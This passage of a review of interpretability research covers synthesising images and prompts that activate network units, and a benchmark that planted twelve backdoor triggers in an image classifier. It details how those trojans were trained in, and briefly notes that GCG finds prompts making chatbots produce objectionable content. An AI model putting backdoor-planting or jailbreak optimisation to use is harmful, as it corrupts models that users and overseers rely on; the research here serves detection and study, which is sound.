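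Fel and colleagues also measured how the random changes affected FlexiViT pictures. With cropping and noise, the pictures had a class score of about 5 and a distance of 618 from real images of the class, measured in the network's activations. Without cropping, the score rose to 8.2 and the distance to 680. Without cropping or noise, they rose to 11.7 and 707. The pictures that activated the class output most were therefore the least like photographs of the class by this measure.

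A fixed spectrum also limits what a picture can show. An evenly striped image has nearly all its energy in a few waves, so no choice of phases can produce it from an average spectrum. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that realism isn't the same as explanation. They point out that a picture might have to depart from the spectrum of natural images to show a spurious feature, which is something the network relies on although it doesn't belong to the class.

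### Matching the activations of real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) searches for an image whose intermediate activations are distributed like those of real images, instead of maximising the unit's activation. For a class output, the real images are 50 random photographs of the class. For a unit inside the network, they are the patches of training images that activate the unit most.

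The computer records each channel's activations for the reference photographs at several layers, sorts them by size and averages the sorted lists. It sorts the synthesised picture's activations the same way and compares the two lists in order. Suppose a channel has four positions and the averaged reference values are 0, 1, 2 and 9. If the synthesised picture gives 8, 6, 7 and 1, the targets for those positions are 9, 1, 2 and 0. The mean squared difference is 13, almost all of it from the 6 and the 7. The picture repeats a pattern that the photographs contain only once. The search removes the repeats, but it can put the remaining one anywhere because sorting discards positions.

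Matching everything in the reference images would copy their backgrounds too. In one ResNet-50 example, a channel responded to the background of a reference image for an ear-detecting unit, though the background was irrelevant to that unit. For units inside the network, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score before matching. The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, a feature attribution method that traces a unit's activation back through the network and divides it among the earlier units.

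Using relevance scores directly answers the objection about unused parts. Görgün and colleagues normally leave relevance out for class outputs. When they added it for the mushroom class "agaric", the picture kept only the cap and the colour of the spores. People also use the stem to recognise a mushroom, so the researchers describe the choice as a trade-off between legibility and faithfulness. If the relevance scores are right, the more recognisable mushroom, made without them, contains parts that ResNet-50 hardly used. But the scores come from an attribution method, and different methods can give different scores for the same prediction.

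VITAL does very well on ordinary tests. ResNet-50 assigned 99.9% of VITAL's class pictures to the intended class, compared with 29.4% of MACO's. CLIP, which wasn't used to make the pictures, recognised 66.6% of VITAL's, 12.9% of MACO's and 69.1% of a set of real photographs. VITAL also worked on two other convolutional networks and two large vision transformers, which assigned between 89.6% and almost 100% of the pictures to the right class.

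However, the references can change the synthesized picture even when the network stays the same. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 images from other classes to the references, ResNet-50 still assigned 99.9% of the pictures to the intended class, but CLIP's recognition rate fell to 47.3%. So we can't tell what the references added from the accuracy of the network being studied. VITAL also needs dataset examples before it can start, so it loses one of the main advantages of synthesis.

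### Guiding a diffusion model

Newer methods use a diffusion model as the generator, which turns noise into an image step by step. Many of these models, including Stable Diffusion, also follow a caption. *Diffexplainer* (2024) adjusts the numerical representation of the caption until the resulting picture activates the chosen unit, while *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a caption in words. *DEXTER* maximises the activation when the target is a unit inside the network, and the logarithm of the softmax probability when the target is a class.

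In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) search more freely by adjusting both the initial noise and a separate caption representation for each denoising step, passing the gradient back through the whole process. The search starts from the name of an object found in the training images that most activate the unit. In a 152-layer ImageNet classifier, they found four units that responded to water, each strongly activated only by its own kind of water.

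Augustin and colleagues also experimented with real photographs, and these results bear more directly on the objection. They edited each photograph to raise or lower one unit's activation, while penalising changes to the main object. In a picture of a fiddler crab, raising one ResNet-50 unit made the surrounding sand more prominent, and lowering it removed the sand. The network's confidence in "fiddler crab" differed greatly between the two edited images.

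They also took photographs of a fireboat and an alligator, and increased the activation of a combination of units associated with "great white shark". The surface of the water changed, and the network predicted a great white shark, although no shark had appeared. The boat is visible before and after, so its presence can't explain the new prediction. Ruling out parts of an image in this way requires a pair of pictures. The diffusion model may still change several things together, such as the colour and texture of the water, and the pair doesn't show which of them caused the new prediction.

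A diffusion model can also supply just the starting picture. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* generates one by amplifying a feature inside Stable Diffusion, then improves the picture by gradient ascent. Without this starting picture, every search in the tuning experiments collapsed into noise. For one feature, though, some results were plain images that still resembled the starting picture.

### Which constraint adds the least bias?

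*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, published in May 2026, treats the choice of constraint as a mathematical problem. It first argues against searching for a single best picture. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time is more likely to produce 100 heads in a row than any other particular sequence of 100 flips, yet a typical sequence has about 60 heads. Similarly, the highest-scoring picture may be quite unlike the pictures that usually activate a unit.

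The alternative is a whole distribution of pictures, q, that activates the unit strongly on average and otherwise stays close to the distribution of natural images, p. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over pictures x drawn from q. Among all distributions whose average activation is at least some chosen level, the one with the smallest KL is

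q(x) = p(x)·exp(βf(x)) / Z

The number β depends on the chosen level, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Pictures become more probable the more they activate the unit, but no picture's probability falls to zero.

Suppose 90% of natural images give a unit an activation of 0, 9% give it 1 and 1% give it 2. With β at about 2.4, each extra point of activation multiplies an image's weight by 11. The three groups' shares become 29%, 32% and 39%, and the average activation is 1.1. Keeping only the images that activate the unit gives the same average, with shares of 0%, 90% and 10%. The KL divergence from the natural distribution is about 1.5 with gradual weighting and 2.3 with the cutoff, so gradual weighting departs less from natural images. It also includes many images that don't activate the unit.

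The result is correct, but it concerns bias relative to photographs. If two pictures give the unit the same activation, the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so they stay as common relative to each other as they are among photographs. Suppose a unit responds only to wheels, and 95% of the photographs that activate it to a certain level show whole cars. Then 95% of the pictures drawn at that level will also show whole cars. The principle adds as little as possible to what photographs contain, but by design it keeps everything that normally accompanies the feature. A very large collection of dataset examples has the same problem, because a bird and its branch appear together.

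EnergyDPS puts the principle into practice. At each cleaning step, a diffusion model estimates the finished picture. The computer measures the unit's activation on this estimate and changes the noisy picture slightly to raise that activation. EnergyDPS only approximates q, the distribution in the proof, because sampling from it exactly would require a correction that is generally impossible to calculate. It uses no captions, so its pictures aren't limited to what a caption can describe. For one feature, *DEXTER* reached an activation of only 1.4, while the other methods reached around 15.

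The main experiment used 100 features that a variant of a sparse autoencoder had found in a convolutional version of DINOv3, a recent image model. At similar average activations, EnergyDPS scored 0.58 on an automatic measure of image quality, compared with 0.42 for the MACO baseline and 0.33 for *Diffexplainer*. But the appendix describes the MACO baseline as a search that adjusts pixels directly, whereas the published MACO, by Fel and colleagues, adjusts only phases, so the comparison may not apply to it.

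Comparing pictures at several levels of activation partly addresses the problem of accompanying features. For one feature, EnergyDPS pictures with low activation showed green, court-like surfaces with lines, often without a ball. At higher levels, a tennis ball always appeared, while the surroundings varied more. If the surroundings can vary without lowering the activation, the strongest responses probably depend mainly on the ball. A single picture with high activation would not have shown that the feature also responds weakly to the court.

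### What separates a legible picture from a faithful one

A picture is legible if people can recognise what it shows, and faithful if it shows only what the unit responds to. The speckle from an unconstrained search may be faithful but illegible. If a unit responds only to a mushroom's cap, a picture of the whole mushroom is legible but not entirely faithful. The theory behind EnergyDPS uses a weaker definition, which counts a picture as faithful if it activates the unit strongly enough.

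Most of the reported measures concern legibility or the network's response to the picture as a whole:

| Measure | What it measures | A misleading picture that could score well |
|---|---|---|
| Activation, or accuracy on the network under study | The network's response to the whole picture | An object of which the unit uses one part |
| FID and KID | How closely a set of pictures resembles a set of real ones, in a classifier's activations | A typical photograph with an irrelevant background |
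| Recognition by CLIP or other classifiers | Whether other networks find the intended class in the picture | The usual look of a class, without this network's peculiarities |
| NRQM and QualiCLIP | Visual quality, without a comparison image | Any clear, attractive picture |
| Raters' scores | Whether people see a clear common theme in a set of pictures | A theme supplied by the generator |

Two experiments with EnergyDPS show how poorly these measures can track faithfulness. In one, the researchers replaced the diffusion model with one trained only on photographs of faces and kept the same 100 randomly chosen DINOv3 features. They conclude that a narrow prior can distort the pictures, yet NRQM barely changed, from 6.78 to 6.74, and both image-quality scores stayed above those of the MACO baseline.

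In the other experiment, they guided the pictures towards a caption describing a great white shark while keeping one feature's activation between about 16 and 18. The subject of the pictures changed markedly as they matched the caption more closely, so very different pictures can produce a high activation. Finding out whether a particular part of a picture matters requires changing that part and measuring the activation again.

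## How are texts built that activate a language model's neurons?

A researcher can easily swap one word in a text, leave the others alone, and measure the activation again. Finding a text worth testing is harder. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In *What does BERT dream of?*, Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) tried to adapt feature visualisation to BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. They note that a pixel can change gradually from green to red, but there is nothing between the words "green" and "red".

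### Why gradient ascent fails on text

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Gradient ascent can adjust these numbers just as it adjusts pixels, but the result usually doesn't match any token's embedding. To get a text, the researcher has to pick the token with the nearest embedding, and that token may hardly activate the neuron.

Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, compared optimised embeddings with real words for 924 neurons, using inputs one word long. The optimised embeddings produced an average activation of 42.5, while the best real word for each neuron, found by trying the whole vocabulary, averaged 1.28. The optimised embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.12 to the nearest word, slightly less than the similarity between "sofa" and "unit"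 (0.15). For 99.7% of the neurons, the nearest word wasn't the one that activated the neuron most.

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that words use only about 3% of a neuron's potential, and they doubt that a word can faithfully describe a neuron. But BERT never receives these optimised embeddings when it processes text. The high activations they produce are real responses to inputs that don't occur in use, like the activations that speckle produces in an image classifier.

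Another approach starts with a weighted mixture of tokens and gradually forces the weight onto one of them. *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) used it to find short phrases that activated neurons in a small network more than the results of a simple search through a text collection did. Bäuerle and Wexler tried the approach on BERT, where it worked for only some neurons. In one sentence, the word "hands" would have activated one neuron most, but the search gave it too little weight and ended up choosing among three word fragments. Another neuron responded to "for" but much less to words with similar embeddings, which makes "for" hard to find by following a gradient.

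### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

More successful methods use only real tokens, and use the gradient just to suggest swaps. Suppose the current token's embedding is (1, 1), and the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to that embedding is (2, −1). Swapping in a token with the embedding (2, 1) should raise the activation by 2, and swapping in one with (1, 3) should lower it by 2. These estimates are rough, because the new token's embedding may be far from the current one. But a single backward pass gives an estimate for every token at every position. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a prompt of 12 tokens, that is 600,000 possible swaps, and the method can try only the promising ones.

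Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, uses this idea to find prompts that make chatbots produce objectionable content. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, extended it into Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which also tries to keep the prompt readable. EPO looks for the prompt t that maximises

L(t) = f(t) − λC(t)

where f(t) is the activation and C(t) is the prompt's cross-entropy. To compute the cross-entropy, a language model estimates the probability of each token given the ones before it, and the computer averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the cross-entropy would be about 3.9. Fluent text has a low cross-entropy because its words are fairly predictable. The weight λ sets how much fluency counts.

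Nobody knows in advance which λ will suit a neuron, so EPO searches with several at once:

1. The computer starts with eight random prompts of 12 tokens each, and eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10.
2. It computes the gradient of the objective for each prompt and lists the 512 most promising tokens at each position.
3. It makes 32 copies of each prompt, changes one token in each copy to a token from the list, and runs all 256 copies through the model to measure their activation and cross-entropy.
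4. For each λ, it keeps the copy with the highest score. The same copy can win for several values.

The computer repeats the last three steps 300 times. Every 30 rounds, it also picks a random λ and keeps only the best prompt for that value, which helps the search escape dead ends. The result is a frontier of prompts, each more fluent than any that activates the neuron more strongly.

Thompson and colleagues tested EPO on Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters. For one neuron in layer 27, they report seven prompts on the frontier. The table shows the scores of three of these prompts, calculated from the published activations and cross-entropies.

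| Prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy | Score, λ = 0.1 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "wont get it. I think Jace is the best m" | 2.27 | 3.37 | 1.93 | −1.10 | **−31.4** |
| "wont win it. I think Jace is the best m" | 2.66 | 3.64 | 2.30 | **−0.98** | −33.7 |
| "selection poker is. ALL predict JLO being the first m" | 4.59 | 7.35 | **3.85** | −2.76 | −68.9 |

At λ = 0.1, the poker prompt has the best score of all seven because its extra activation outweighs its poor fluency. The second prompt scores best at λ = 1, and the first scores best at λ = 10. Excerpts of 12 tokens from the Pile, the text collection Pythia was trained on, have an average cross-entropy of 3.7. Thompson and colleagues regard anything below 6 as reasonably ordinary text, which excludes the poker prompt.

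The frontier also includes a version of the first prompt with the final "m" changed to a full stop, which lowers the activation from 2.27 to −0.11. The letter clearly matters in this prompt, but the comparison doesn't show whether it would have the same effect after other sentences.

### What EPO found about an "example" neuron

Thompson and colleagues studied one neuron in layer 10 more closely, running EPO 60 times. They compared the resulting prompts with the 64 dataset examples that activated the neuron most strongly, taken from 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of 4, the synthesised prompts produced activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the dataset examples. The highest activation overall, 10.16, came from a much less fluent prompt.

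The neuron responds to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". EPO also found misspellings such as "exmaple", and combinations such as "ie for example", which people rarely write. Thompson and colleagues infer that the neuron detects several phrases and responds more when a prompt contains more than one. This is plausible, but the prompts they list don't establish it. One ending in "so for example" reached 7.34 and one ending in "(ie example, if" reached 6.71, but the rest of their wording also differs. A better test would add and remove "ie" in the same prompt.

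The label "example neuron" also describes only the neuron's strong responses, because many unrelated prompts produce activations of up to 5. A single run could have missed the pattern, since the highest activation varied from 2.4 to 10.2 across the 60 runs.

Results for other units were less clear. EPO's prompts activated a neuron in layer 3 more strongly than the best dataset example, which reached 4.6, but they included component words such as "nodal", numbered lists and the word "depending", and the researchers couldn't work out what the neuron does. They also tried 50 random directions in each of seven layers. EPO beat a search through 100 million tokens of the Pile when its prompts could be gibberish, but the search did slightly better when the prompts had to have a cross-entropy below 6.

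### From neurons to sparse autoencoder features

Later work mostly targets the features of sparse autoencoders, which tend to respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons do. In *Evolutionary Prompt Optimization for SAE Feature Visualization*, Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024) applied EPO to features in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 1 2B. They had thought, from dataset examples, that one feature responded to text about something being prohibited. The prompts synthesised for that feature were mostly about meetings, so they concluded that their first interpretation was probably wrong.

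They also found that the fluency penalty can introduce artifacts. Their prompts kept starting with odd fragments such as "increa" and "secon", because the model assigned these a high probability at the start of a text. Someone who didn't know this might have thought that the feature responded to the fragments. The researchers solved the problem by putting a normal chat opening before each prompt.

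*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that includes 205 features from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and proposes two ways to make larger changes than single-token swaps. EPO-Assist periodically gives the current prompts to GPT-4o, which suggests new versions. EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens that contribute most to the activation, along with some random ones, and rewrites the rest using a language model that can fill gaps.

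The results below are for 102 Gemma features. Each activation is divided by the strongest one recorded for that feature in a large text collection, so 3 means three times as strong.

| Method | Average relative activation | Features on which it beat dataset examples |
|---|---|---|
| EPO | 3.11 | 95.9% |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 94.9% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 96.9% |
| GCG | 2.11 | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o, given the feature's description and dataset examples | 0.45 | 17.3% |
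| Dataset examples | 0.85 | – |

The averages may be unreliable, since one dataset example scored 35, which should be impossible if the recorded maximum were right. Comparisons between methods on the same feature don't have this problem, because both activations are divided by the same number. The benchmark also defines fluency loosely. It allows a cross-entropy of up to 9, so the poker prompt would qualify if the benchmark's model gave it a similar value.

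ContextBench also has tasks in which the search edits one sentence of a story to change the word that the model predicts later. In a story about a healthcare plan, EPO added a mention of shingles to make "rash" more likely. In 8 of 20 stories that the researchers checked, it inserted the target word itself. In a third set of tasks, EPO rarely recovered planted triggers.

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) addresses EPO's tendency to get stuck. The method first builds several groups of prompts by repeatedly adding likely tokens and keeping the best results. It then improves the prompts by swapping tokens, using the gradient to choose some replacements and the model's own predictions to choose others. On 486 features of Gemma 2 2B, it reached a higher activation than EPO for 78.6% and than GCG for 70.4%. EPO was at some disadvantage because the comparison ignored fluency and gave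 it 50 rounds instead of the original 300.

Cardoso and colleagues also found that, among the swaps selected using the gradient, those that raised the activation were spread almost evenly through the gradient's ranking, though the largest increases were concentrated near the top. This helps explain why swaps drawn from the model's own predictions are useful.

In the same study, three raters scored prompts for 60 features from 1 to 5 by how clearly they showed the feature's pattern. Surprisingly, adding a fluency penalty to GCG made no significant difference to the ratings, while prompts with higher activations tended to get better ones. Perhaps restricting prompts to real tokens already helps keep them interpretable, as penalties do for images. But the raters had also seen a description and dataset examples, and the top score was for prompts that closely matched those examples, so a prompt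 that revealed something new about the feature could have scored lower.

Fluency matters even less when the aim is to change a model's behaviour. In *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, Saini, Tang and Liu (2026) used EPO to find prompts that steer models away from traits such as sycophancy. The most effective prompts were often incoherent or mixed several languages.

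### Why most descriptions still come from dataset examples

Researchers usually describe a unit by collecting its dataset examples from a large body of text and asking another language model what they have in common. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) traces this procedure to 2023 work on GPT-2. It is still common. *ADAG* (2026) applies it to excerpts that activate a neuron, and *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies it to documents that activate a feature alongside others that don't.

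The main reason is computing time. One pass through a text collection provides examples for thousands of units, whereas synthesis needs a new search for each. Cardoso and colleagues report about 80 seconds per search on one graphics processor. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, and the sparse autoencoders they used have 16,384 features per layer, so covering them all would take that processor about 13 months. Synthesis is faster for a researcher studying a single new direction, because finding examples in the text collection would still require running the model on all of it.

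A text collection also shows how a unit behaves at ordinary levels of activation. Golimblevskaia and colleagues sample excerpts from the whole range of activations so that the description of a unit doesn't depend only on the extremes. EPO's frontier includes some weaker prompts, but they are stages in a search for strong ones and may not be typical of the text that activates the unit weakly.

### Checking a description

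Descriptions based on dataset examples can still be quite inaccurate. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, all among the highest scoring by GPT-4's own measure. Only 64% of the test cases that fitted a description activated its neuron, and only 50% of those that activated a neuron fitted its description. One neuron described as responding to days of the week responded to "Wednesday" and "Philadelphia" but not to "Thursday".

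The usual scoring had missed these errors because it used ten excerpts per neuron, five with the highest activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The top excerpts will all contain "2000". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random excerpts does is about 0.5%, so the error will almost certainly go unnoticed.

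The simplest way to find such errors is to write texts that fit the description and see whether they activate the unit. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has a language model do this repeatedly and revise the description after each test. One feature in Qwen3-4B was described as "English negative contractions using 'n't'". The test texts with "won't" and "don't" didn't activate it at all, and the revised description covers only "can't".

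Han and colleagues tested 120 features from three models. In the largest improvement, the success rate for writing new activating texts from the descriptions rose from 0.12 to 0.67. SAGE has an advantage on this measure because it revises its descriptions using the same kind of test. Its descriptions were only modestly better at predicting activations on other texts, with gains of 0 to 0.18.

Tests written from a description of a unit are unlikely to reveal other things the unit responds to. A search such as EPO is better suited to finding them, because it doesn't start from the description. In ContextBench, Graham and colleagues found a feature with a misleading description that mostly responds to the number "1". Another feature seemed to respond to recent celebrities, based on its dataset examples, but famous people from the past activated it more strongly. A search also makes it easier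 to find rare triggers such as "exmaple", which a researcher might otherwise have to scan a huge collection of text to find. Because results vary so much between runs, a search that finds no counterexample is only weak evidence for the description.

*Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* (2025) uses gradient descent to optimize a feature's description instead of an input text. The method adjusts a label, such as "animal", until a language model given the label can predict which tokens activate the feature. This improves the model's predictions for the texts used in the search, but the method doesn't look for new texts on which the label fails.

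Synthesis can also help distinguish the properties of a text that activate a feature from those that only accompany them. For example, if a feature's dataset examples are all French recipes, but a search produces an English recipe that activates it just as strongly, then French isn't necessary. But the fluency penalty favours words that usually occur together, so the prompt may contain ingredients or measurements that don't affect the activation, much as an image generator may add grass to a picture of a lawn mower.

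Swapping tokens can show which parts of a text activate a neuron. Thompson and colleagues tried 32 replacements for each token in some of their prompts and recorded how far the activation fell. For a neuron in layer 2, only the tokens near the end of the prompt mattered, while one in layer 17 depended on earlier words. The same kind of test works on real texts. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* includes instructions for a language model to remove the described feature from a document while changing as little else as possible. If the unit remains just as active after a successful edit, something else in the document must be activating it.

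## Does synthesis find planted faults better than attribution does?

Nobody has a complete list of an ordinary network's faults, so someone who finds a suspicious image can't check whether it points to a real one. In 2023, Casper and colleagues got around this by planting 12 trojans in one ResNet-50 and testing how well different tools revealed the triggers. Since they had chosen every trigger, they could mark each answer right or wrong.

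### Twelve trojans in one network

The researchers took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, tampered with a few of the photographs, and trained the network for two more passes through the whole set.

A patch trojan is triggered by a small picture pasted anywhere in a photograph. Planting one meant pasting a 64-by-64-pixel picture into about one in 3,000 training images, each 224 by 224 pixels, and changing those images' labels. The patch's colours were varied, noise was added and its edges were blurred, because the network might otherwise have learned to respond to any sharp-edged square.

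A style trojan is triggered by the look of the whole photograph. For this type, the researchers redrew one image in 3,000 in the style of another picture, such as a jaguar's coat. Natural-feature trojans needed no change to the pixels. The researchers used an object detector to find photographs that already contained a fork, for example, and relabelled about one training image in 1,500 as a cicada.

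| Trigger | Type | Photographs affected | Resulting label | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley | Patch | Any | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | Patch | Any | Albatross | 93.3% |
| Green star | Patch | Wallets | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | Patch | Red wolves | Goose | 92.0% |
| Jaguar | Style | Any | Vizsla (a dog) | 98.1% |
| Elephant skin | Style | Any | Ice cream | 100% |
| Jellybeans | Style | Piggy banks | Ruler | 96.0% |
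| Wood grain | Style | Ladles | Capuchin | 82.0% |
| Fork | Natural feature | Any | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Apple | Natural feature | Any | Bucket | 38.7% |
| Sandwich | Natural feature | Any | Cellphone | 37.2% |
| Donut | Natural feature | Any | Spoonbill | 42.8% |

Four of the trojans each work only on photographs of one class. For example, a green star should make the network label a wallet as an orangutan but have no effect on a photograph of a dog. To teach the network this combination, for every wallet they altered, the researchers also added a star to a photograph from another class and left its label unchanged. After this training, accuracy on ordinary photographs was 2.9 percentage points lower than before.

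The network may not have learned exactly what the researchers planted. For example, it might give the bullfrog label to any yellow disc with dark marks. A picture of such a disc would then accurately show what the network learned, but if people didn't recognise it as a smiley, it would count as a failure on the benchmark.

### Sixteen attribution methods and an edge detector

Attribution needs an input that contains the trigger, so Casper and colleagues put patch triggers into 100 photographs. They ran 16 attribution methods from Captum, a software library, on the ResNet-50 and on a VGG-19 with the same patch trojans. Each method produced a map with a number between −1 and 1 for every pixel. The correct map was 1 where the patch was and 0 everywhere else. They scored each map by its Pearson correlation with the correct map, which is 1 if the two have the same pattern and about 0 if they are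 unrelated.

For comparison, the researchers scored a simple edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using the network. If an attribution method does no better than this, its score is no evidence that it reflects anything about the network's behaviour.

Only occlusion, the covering technique that Zeiler and Fergus used in 2013, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods beat it modestly on average, and the remaining ten did not. Five of the six methods that alter the input and measure the effect beat the edge detector on average, compared with one of the ten that use gradients.

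The scoring is rather strict, though. A patch covers about 8% of the image. A map that marked exactly a quarter of the patch and nothing outside it would have a correlation of only about 0.48, even though a viewer would find the trigger at once. If the network relies mainly on the smiley's eyes and mouth, an accurate map would mark those and score lower for leaving out the rest. Occlusion covers whole blocks of pixels, which may suit this scoring. The researchers warn that occlusion is known to work poorly on very small features, very large ones and sets of features.

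Other tests of attribution have since used planted triggers as the correct answer. One of them, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), doesn't compare attribution with synthesis.

### Nine ways to synthesise a trigger

The synthesis methods received the label that the trojan produces, such as "cicada", but no images with triggers. Five of the nine also worked on photographs of the affected class when the trojan had one. Each method made 100 images per trojan, and the researchers kept the ten that best met that method's objective.

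Four of the nine methods are versions of feature visualisation. They maximise either the class output or neurons in the layer just before it, and they represent the image with either Fourier coefficients or a CPPN, a small network that turns a pixel's position into a colour.

TABOR, short for "TrojAn Backdoor inspection based on non-convex Optimization and Regularization", comes from computer security. It searches for a mask, which sets the pixels to replace, and a pattern to put there, so that the network gives the altered photographs the target label. Penalties keep the altered area small. TABOR's inventors recovered triggers of a few pixels but had difficulty with larger and more complex ones. Casper and colleagues first reproduced the results for small triggers, then adjusted the settings for their own triggers. For style trojans, they let the pattern cover the whole image.

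An adversarial patch is a square of pixels that produces a chosen label when somebody pastes it into a photograph. The search looks for the patch δ that maximises

average over x, t and l of log p(c | x with t(δ) pasted at l) − λ·TV(δ)

where c is the target label, x is a photograph, t is a random change to the patch such as a rotation, l is a random location, and TV is total variation. Feature visualisation asks for a whole picture that activates the class output. An adversarial patch has to override a photograph of something else, which is also what a planted patch does.

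Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (*Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, 2021) build the patch with an image generator and adjust the generator's internal activations instead of the pixels. The resulting patches tend to contain recognisable features, which a person can use to guess what misleads the network. The guess is easy to test with a copy/paste attack. If the patch that makes the network answer "cicada" looks like a fork, you paste a real photograph of a fork into other photographs and see whether the network labels them cicadas.

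The two new methods in the 2023 study build on these robust feature-level adversaries. One adjusts the generator's weights, so a single search gives a generator that can produce any number of different patches.

The other new method is SNAFUE, or "Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings", which uses synthetic patches to find real images:

1. It makes ten synthetic patches with the image generator.
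2. It runs these patches and about 265,000 small natural images through the network, and compares their activations in the layer before the class outputs.
3. It takes the 300 natural images most similar to a synthetic patch, leaving out any for which the target label is among the network's ten highest-scoring classes.
4. It pastes each of the 300 into 50 photographs and keeps the ten that raise the probability of the target label most.

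SNAFUE's results are photographs, so people can recognise them more easily, and the last step confirms that they affect the network. But SNAFUE can't find a trigger that is missing from its collection, and it may overlook one that is there. When the researchers added the four patch triggers to the collection, its ten images included the right one in only two of four cases.

### What people recognised

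For each method, 100 contractors looked at ten images per trojan and chose the trigger from eight options. Another 100 saw the images from all nine methods together. The wrong options were similar to the trigger in colour or meaning. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four trojans of each type and over all 12.

| Method | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 |
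|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Inner neurons, Fourier | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Class output, Fourier | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Inner neurons, CPPN | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Class output, CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Robust feature-level adversaries | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Generator variant | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
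| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

The best single method scored 47%, and all nine together scored 49%, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Some later descriptions of the benchmark wrongly give 49% as the best single method's score.

Results varied much more between trojans than the averages suggest. For each of the eight patch and natural-feature triggers, at least one method led 69% or more of people to the right answer, but no method did so for all eight. Robust feature-level adversaries scored 98% for the fork, while the generator variant scored 1%. For the strawberry, the generator variant did better, with 69% against 10%. Someone who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which set of images to trust. Seeing all the sets together doesn't solve this problem, since only 35% of people identified the strawberry from the combined set, about half the share who did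 so from the generator variant's images alone.

Every method failed on the style triggers. TABOR's images for the jellybeans trigger were essentially noise, even though 45% of people chose the right answer. Casper and colleagues suspect that people who had to choose something chose whichever option the noise resembled. With 100 people, the standard error is at most five percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the score, but a shared bias towards one option would produce the same result. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a method works unless its images also look like the trigger. Several of the methods were also badly suited to style triggers, because they build a patch to paste into a photograph, while a style trojan responds to a change in the entire image.

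Methods with strong priors did well here. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, written for a later contest on the same network, describes TABOR's prior as weak and that of robust feature-level adversaries as strong. It predicts that heavily constrained images will help, because the researchers deliberately chose triggers that people can recognise. If the triggers had been meaningless textures, a generator that tends to draw recognisable objects might have been a handicap, so these results don't show which prior is best for faults in general.

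The researchers also tried replacing the people with CLIP, which chose among the same options. Robust feature-level adversaries then scored lowest of the nine methods (6%), and Fourier pictures of the class output scored highest (21%). With people, the adversaries had ranked first and the Fourier pictures near the bottom. Automatic scoring would be much cheaper, but on this evidence it would have picked the wrong method.

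### Why pictures of inner neurons helped less

In the survey, CPPN pictures of the class output scored 37%, while CPPN pictures of the neurons just before it scored 24%. With Fourier coefficients, both scored 12%, about the same as guessing, so only the CPPN results show a difference. The lower score for the inner neurons seems surprising, because a network that labels forks as cicadas might have an inner neuron that responds to forks, and pictures of that neuron would show the trigger.

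Casper and colleagues give two likely reasons. The network probably recognises a trigger through a pattern of activity across many neurons, so no single picture shows it. Also, ten neurons that contribute to "cicada" will include several unrelated to the trigger, whose pictures are a distraction.

The way the researchers chose the ten neurons may also have affected the results. They doubled each neuron's activation on ordinary validation photographs and kept the ten that raised the class score most on average. The class score is a weighted sum of these activations, so doubling a neuron's activation raises the score on average by the neuron's weight times its average activation. Suppose a fork neuron has a weight of 2 but rarely responds, with an average activation of 0.01, so doubling it adds 0.02. An insect-wing neuron with a weight of 0.5 and an average activation of 0.2 adds 0.1 and ranks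 higher, even though the fork neuron has four times as much effect for the same activation. The procedure therefore favours neurons that are often active in ordinary photographs and could easily miss one that responds to a rare trigger.

The feature visualisation software also sometimes returned plain grey images for inner neurons, and people saw a grey image when all ten attempts failed. The result is evidence against this way of choosing and visualising inner neurons, but a better selection might have matched or beaten the class output.

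### Why the study doesn't give a ranking

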